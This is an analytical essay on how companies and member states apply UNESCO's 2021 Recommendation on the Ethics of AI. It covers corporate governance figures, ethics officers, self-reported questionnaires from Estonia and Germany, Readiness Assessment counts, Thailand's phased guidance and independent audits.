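Companies were much more willing to announce a strategy than to describe how they controlled AI. At the May 2024 session, Ashutosh Chadha of Microsoft had offered a possible reason. He said that companies that suffer a cyberattack often keep quiet for fear that others will go after them, and argued that they must not be so secretive about AI. A company that publishes an impact assessment also becomes easier to criticise in detail, because critics can quote it.

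The figures on governance frameworks matter most for Feinholz's argument about soft law. Among the companies that said they followed a framework, 53% named the EU's AI Act, although nearly half of those companies were based outside the EU. The next most common were a US government framework for managing AI risks, at 12%, and a set of international technical standards, at 10%. UNESCO's Recommendation was also one of the standard options, so at most 10% named it, or about 39 companies, little more than 1% of the sample.

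The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO concluded that companies are "a lot more likely to adhere to a framework" when the law requires it, which is awkward for UNESCO because it promotes voluntary rules. Feinholz could fairly answer that the Recommendation is addressed to governments. A Thai bank that follows guidance from its central bank may be applying UNESCO's principles without naming them. Even so, the comparison shows that few companies look to the Recommendation directly, more than four years after its adoption.

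### Ethics officers and commercial pressure

Most companies in the same data did not report having the kind of ethics officer Feinholz describes. Among companies worth at least $50 billion, 16.4% reported having independent AI ethics resources of some kind, compared with 6% of those worth less than $2 billion. Her essay uses "deben" (must) for these officers, but the member states agreed only to encourage companies to consider the idea, so a company can follow the text without appointing one. UNESCO kept the weaker wording in its 2021 announcement, which India Education Diary's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement* reprints.

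Telefónica's board approved a set of AI principles in 2024, its compliance officer oversees how the company applies them, and each business unit has specially trained "Responsible AI Champions". This is more than most companies report, although the account relies on Telefónica's own information. The champions also work for the units whose projects they are supposed to question, which limits their independence.

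Mira Wolf-Bauwens's objection at the Geneva session, based on the overselling she had seen at IBM, shows why that matters. She thought her physicist colleagues would reject a list of principles from a philosopher, so she interviewed them about why they did the work. They said they hoped to find better materials for capturing carbon or to develop drugs faster, and she believed them. In her view, these motives faded once people had to sell a product and defer to those with more power in the team. If she is right, training individuals in ethics will achieve little unless a company also changes what it rewards.

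Her second criticism was that when people in the technology industry talk about ethics, they usually mean compliance with existing law. By that definition, a company can do as it likes in any area that lawmakers have not regulated. The criticism also applies to the 2024 commitment, whose promise of remedies "in line with domestic legislation" allows this reading.

Wolf-Bauwens ended by asking how to put a return on investment on ethics, a question she said she had not been able to answer. Feinholz replied that Wolf-Bauwens had "put the light where it has to be" and, short of time, moved on. Feinholz mentioned economic pressure again in her next question to the panel, but asked how governance could keep pace with technology. Nobody on the panel disputed Wolf-Bauwens's account, and Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist who runs the technology company Araya, largely agreed with it. He said that his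 own investors push him to make money, and he worried that some companies were selling brain-related products without scientific validation.

UNESCO's work with the Thomson Reuters Foundation is a partial answer, though Feinholz did not offer it as one. Ten investors, who together manage $1.2 trillion, support the project and encourage the companies they own to take part. They can use the data to compare companies and question the weaker ones. Katie Fowler, who leads the Foundation's work on responsible business, said in Context's *How many companies are ignoring AI's environmental risks?* that the biggest challenge was helping businesses see that responsible AI could also support growth. The evidence that it does is thin. The 2026 publication cites research in which organisations with a visible AI strategy were twice as likely to see revenue grow from AI as those with an informal approach.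 But a strategy need not be ethical, and successful companies may have more money to spend on writing one.

Investors have good reason to care about harms that lead to fines, lawsuits or lost customers, but much less reason to care when the injured person never finds out. When a biased hiring system rejects a woman, for example, she will rarely know why, and the company may never bear any cost. Of the 447 companies that disclosed using AI in human resources, only 7.4% said they consulted staff responsible for diversity and inclusion about their AI projects.

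## How member states report progress and what the evidence shows

Applying the Recommendation is voluntary, but Article VIII of UNESCO's constitution requires member states to report on the laws and other measures they have adopted to carry out the organization's recommendations. A government can submit a report without completing a Readiness Assessment, and it can do both without changing a law or policy. UNESCO's published figures do not always distinguish between reports, completed assessments, and changes to law or policy.

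### The duty to report

Governments first had to submit the Recommendation to their competent national authorities within a year of the session that adopted it. They then report "generally every four years", according to UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a working paper for the experts who wrote the first draft. UNESCO also hoped the reports would identify new risks and principles that might need to be added as AI developed. The paper refers to "inviting" states to report. This is softer than the wording of UNESCO's constitution and closer to practice, because UNESCO cannot penalise a government that does not report.

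For the first round, UNESCO's social and human sciences staff wrote a questionnaire and asked governments to name a contact person by 30 September 2024. A government's answers count as its country's official report, but UNESCO publishes them on its website only if the government agrees. Under UNESCO's usual procedure, its staff compile these self-reported answers into a consolidated report. The Executive Board, made up of 58 elected member states, examines that report and passes it to the General Conference.

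The General Conference met in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, from 30 October to 13 November 2025. This was four years after the Recommendation was adopted, so the session was the natural occasion for the first consolidated report on AI. A limited search did not find that report, so the number of states that replied and their overall results are unknown here. Smedley (2025) does not mention it among the session's highlights in a short account for the UK's National Commission for UNESCO.

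Reporting on UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science, also from 2021, offers a rough comparison. By June 2025, 77 countries (about 40% of the membership) had reported on it, according to UNESCO's *A step towards global open science monitoring* (2025). If the response on AI was similar, most member states did not meet their duty to report.

### What Estonia and Germany answered

Two completed questionnaires are public. Governments first report whether they have shared the Recommendation with their ministries, translated it and held events about it. Later questions cover national strategy, binding laws, data protection, public purchasing, remedies for harm, digital skills and the gender gap. Most questions call for a yes or no, followed by an explanation.

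*Reports from Member States on the Implementation of the 2021 UNESCO Recommendation* (2025), from Estonia's culture ministry (Kultuuriministeerium), shows why a country's answers need to be read with its explanations. Estonia answered yes when asked whether it had a liability regime for harm caused by AI, then explained that its general liability law applies and that it plans no separate regime. It also answered yes on rules for buying AI, although ordinary procurement law applies, supplemented by guidelines. The explanations are candid, but a consolidated report that only counted the yes answers would suggest that Estonia had adopted several AI-specific measures that it had not.

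Estonia expects to carry out the Recommendation largely through structures set up under the EU's AI Act. This is a sensible way to avoid duplication, but it makes the Recommendation's influence very hard to measure, since Estonia would have had to apply the Act anyway. The official who completed Estonia's reporting form also certified it. Estonia gathered material from government and academic bodies, then sent the draft to them and to companies for comment. Its description of the process does not mention civil society groups, which UNESCO had encouraged governments to consult.

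Germany submitted its report in February 2025, and its national commission for UNESCO, the Deutsche UNESCO-Kommission, published it. The report lists 14 federal bodies that had promoted the Recommendation or at least knew about it. It also lists many events, the larger of which had 100 to 140 participants. The most concrete item is FAIR Forward, a development ministry programme that worked with experts from Africa and the Asia-Pacific region to turn the Recommendation's principles into a method for finding and reducing risks in AI projects. The programme tested the method in six partner countries.

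Germany had used neither of UNESCO's assessment methods and did not want a Readiness Assessment. Instead, soon after UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, Germany's national commission had asked Matthias Kettemann, a professor at the University of Innsbruck, for a study of five policy areas. Estonia had not used the methods either, but was interested in an assessment.

### Which countries count as "implementing"

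In 2024, Feinholz wrote that more than fifty countries were implementing the Recommendation. UNESCO was using the same number for its Readiness Assessments. When it announced Chile's report, the first to be finished, UNESCO described "ongoing work with more than fifty countries". Yet UNESCO's *Strategic Results Report, 2024* (2024), which covers 2020 to 2023, states that 50 countries "have so far implemented" the assessment. They cannot all have finished it by then, so "implemented" must include countries that had only started.

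The number of countries taking part has kept growing. In November 2024, BABL AI's *Global AI Ethics Observatory Expands to Drive Inclusive Governance Frameworks Worldwide* (2024) reported that over 55 countries were "actively participating". A year later, UNESCO (2025) said that over 70 were carrying out the assessment. A country seems to qualify by beginning an assessment, whether or not it finishes, publishes the results or acts on them. The count can also leave out active countries such as Germany, which would not qualify through the assessment despite FAIR Forward and the AI Act.

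Growth in the number of countries assessed depends on donors as well as on governments' interest. According to UNESCO, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funds assessments in 15 countries, Japan in 24 and the European Commission in 18. If no country is counted twice, these donors fund assessments in 57 countries, most of the total. A rise from 50 to 70 countries may therefore reflect new grants more than new political commitment.

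Completed assessments are better evidence because they give outsiders findings to compare with later policy. El Salvador presented its report in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. India also presented its report that year, after consulting more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. UNESCO's headline number does not separate countries that have completed their assessments from those still working on them.

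The word "implementation" covers very different activities. iMOVE's *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a February 2024 seminar at which Rwanda's national commission reported on a workshop, Bahrain's on ethics guidelines for teachers and pupils, and Colombia's on including the Recommendation in national strategies and policies. Only the Colombian example concerned national policy as a whole.

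### What the assessments found, and what changed

In its 2025 submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO drew on several assessments to explain why countries struggle to use AI for research and innovation. Many of the obstacles are older than AI:

- Chilean ministries lacked clear coordination on data quality and sharing, and the country had no policies on AI and the environment.
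- In Senegal, farming and environmental tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked poorly in rural areas and for other languages.
- Only 15% of South Africans had basic computer skills, compared with about 44% worldwide.
- Indonesia was spending 0.2% of its national income on research and development.
- In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had internet access, compared with 44% in cities.

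These findings are useful partly because they are unflattering. They also show the limits of an ethics policy. Kenya could adopt every rule in the Recommendation and still have most of its nine data centres in Nairobi, because building more elsewhere takes money that a Readiness Assessment does not provide.

UNESCO did not fully meet its funding target for the Recommendation in 2022 and 2023, which limited its support to countries, and it reported growing competition for money in this field. It also acknowledged that for 2020 to 2023 it had no indicators for outcomes, meaning changes in what people or institutions do. It therefore had no systematic way to show that its work had changed anything in the Recommendation's early years. It had counted outputs instead, sometimes against targets low enough to make performance look very high, using a monitoring system that was 20 years old. It planned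 to correct this in its next programme.

UNESCO's best example of a changed law comes from Chile. It says that Chile's Congress passed a bill on cybersecurity and critical information infrastructure after the assessment report's recommendations, but the government had sent that bill to Congress in 2022, the year before the report. The assessment may therefore have helped the bill pass, but it did not prompt it. UNESCO also says that the findings contributed to a revision of the national AI strategy and provided a basis for a proposed AI law. This is more plausible because advising on the strategy was one purpose of the assessment. Confirming it would require comparing the recommendations with the old and new strategies line by line.

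### What the Observatory publishes

The Observatory is the easiest place to begin such a comparison. It publishes country profiles, drawn largely from each country's Readiness Assessment, and UNESCO's assessment methods. Its AI Ethics and Governance Lab section collects research, toolkits and examples of good practice. According to BABL AI, UNESCO runs the site with the Alan Turing Institute (a British research centre), the International Telecommunication Union and the McGovern Foundation.

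When a profile is public, a journalist or an opposition politician can quote a government's own assessment back to it. But a profile describes a country at the time of the assessment, and a finding about missing laws can be out of date within a year. One of the Observatory's partners, a foundation, pays for some of the assessments. The Observatory is therefore a good source for what UNESCO and governments have found, but not an independent check on them.

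### Thailand

Thailand has done a lot with the Recommendation without passing an AI law. In July 2025, Chaichana Mitrpant told Feinholz's Geneva session, in remarks transcribed by Digital Watch, that a national AI committee was responsible for the country's AI strategy, one pillar of which covers ethics, standards, laws and regulations. When officials put their AI bill on hold, the EU's AI Act was not yet in force, so they had no major law in operation to learn from.

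In the meantime, Mitrpant's agency relied on its AI Governance Center, which monitors risks, and on the guidance it had published. It chose a different method for each group that would have to use that guidance:

| Group | Method | Position in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | A cabinet order to follow the guideline | Proposed, not yet adopted |
| Companies with a regulator | Sector rules written with that regulator | The central bank was drafting a guideline for banks |
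| Small and medium-sized firms | Tools and workshops | Under way |
| The public | Education and awareness | Under way |

The division follows from the limits of the agency's authority and expertise. The cabinet can give orders to ministries, but not to a private hospital or bank. Mitrpant said that his agency also lacked expertise in medicine, energy and banking, so it needed specialists in each sector to decide what was acceptable there. Regulators identify the risks they foresee, and his officials then propose proportionate controls.

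Small firms usually have no such regulator, so the agency promotes good practice instead. It was also exploring whether specialists could watch for threats worldwide and pass on what they learned, so that each developer would not need to do a full risk assessment. This could partly answer the developers' objection to the cost of the bill, because a small company would no longer pay for all of that work itself, but it does not help if the company ignores the warning. Mitrpant called ordinary users the "weakest link", but education gives them little protection against a system they cannot see or refuse.

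Thailand had changed its official guidance, and its central bank was close to changing what it expected of banks. Neither the bill nor the cabinet order was in force. The order is the better test of Feinholz's case for non-binding rules, because it would turn voluntary principles into instructions that a minister could enforce. If the cabinet never adopts it, Thailand's ministries will be free to disregard the country's guidance, even though the documents are good.

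Some of Thailand's neighbours were at an earlier stage. In February 2024 the Philippines was still preparing its Readiness Assessment, with round tables for people working on AI. Cambodia has completed its assessment, which found that the country was working on data protection, cybersecurity and AI ethics guidelines but had no final national AI strategy, and that its institutions were somewhat fragmented (OECD, *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025*, 2026). Thailand's approach would be hard to copy in Cambodia, because it needs capable regulators and an agency able to coordinate them. Bangladesh's report came out on 23 November 2025, exactly four years after the Recommendation was adopted (UNDP, *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, 2025). Governments that started late cannot yet have much to report beyond the assessment itself.

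### Independent checks

When UNESCO presented the Recommendation in 2021, journalists questioned its non-binding status. Officials replied that member states realised the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). Their reply explains why states adopted the Recommendation, but not how anyone would know whether they were following it.

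The Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries independently of UNESCO, suggests that official documents are a poor guide to practice. According to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the index's 2026 edition found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases where a country had an active framework, and in 45% in the Global South. Over the same period, countries in the Global South nearly doubled the average number of topics their frameworks covered, from 2.5 to 4.7. The index does not measure compliance with the Recommendation, and some of the missing evidence may exist but be unpublished. Even so, a questionnaire mainly about whether laws or policies exist would record the new frameworks and could easily miss weak implementation.

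National audit offices provide another check because they sit outside the ministries that run the programmes. Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve of them, including Estonia's, compared their countries' preparedness for AI using more than 92 common questions. The *2026 Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from Israel's Office of the State Comptroller and Ombudsman, distinguishes strategies that a government has approved from drafts it has not formally adopted. On UNESCO's form, each government decides whether a draft counts as a yes.

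UNESCO can reasonably defend self-reporting because it designed the exercise to collect good practice and find out where countries need help, and officials are more likely to admit a weakness when they do not expect a penalty. It asks governments to consult widely before answering. It also publishes assessment reports, and it arranged peer review of some of them at the Bangkok Forum. These steps help safeguard the assessments but do less for the formal reports, which a government can keep off UNESCO's website. UNESCO could improve the next round with little extra work by publishing every reply and asking for a date and a supporting document for each "yes" answer.

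### The United States' withdrawal

The United States is due to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026. It was not a member when the Recommendation was adopted, rejoined in July 2023 as the 194th member state, and announced in July 2025 that it would withdraw again.

The United States' return had added $150.8 million to UNESCO's regular budget for 2024 and 2025, according to UNESCO. That budget pays for permanent expertise and the work UNESCO's rules require, including handling states' reports. The Readiness Assessments rely more on outside donors, so the American withdrawal may affect them less directly than it affects the reporting system. The withdrawal also ends the American government's duty to report, even though OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are based in the United States.
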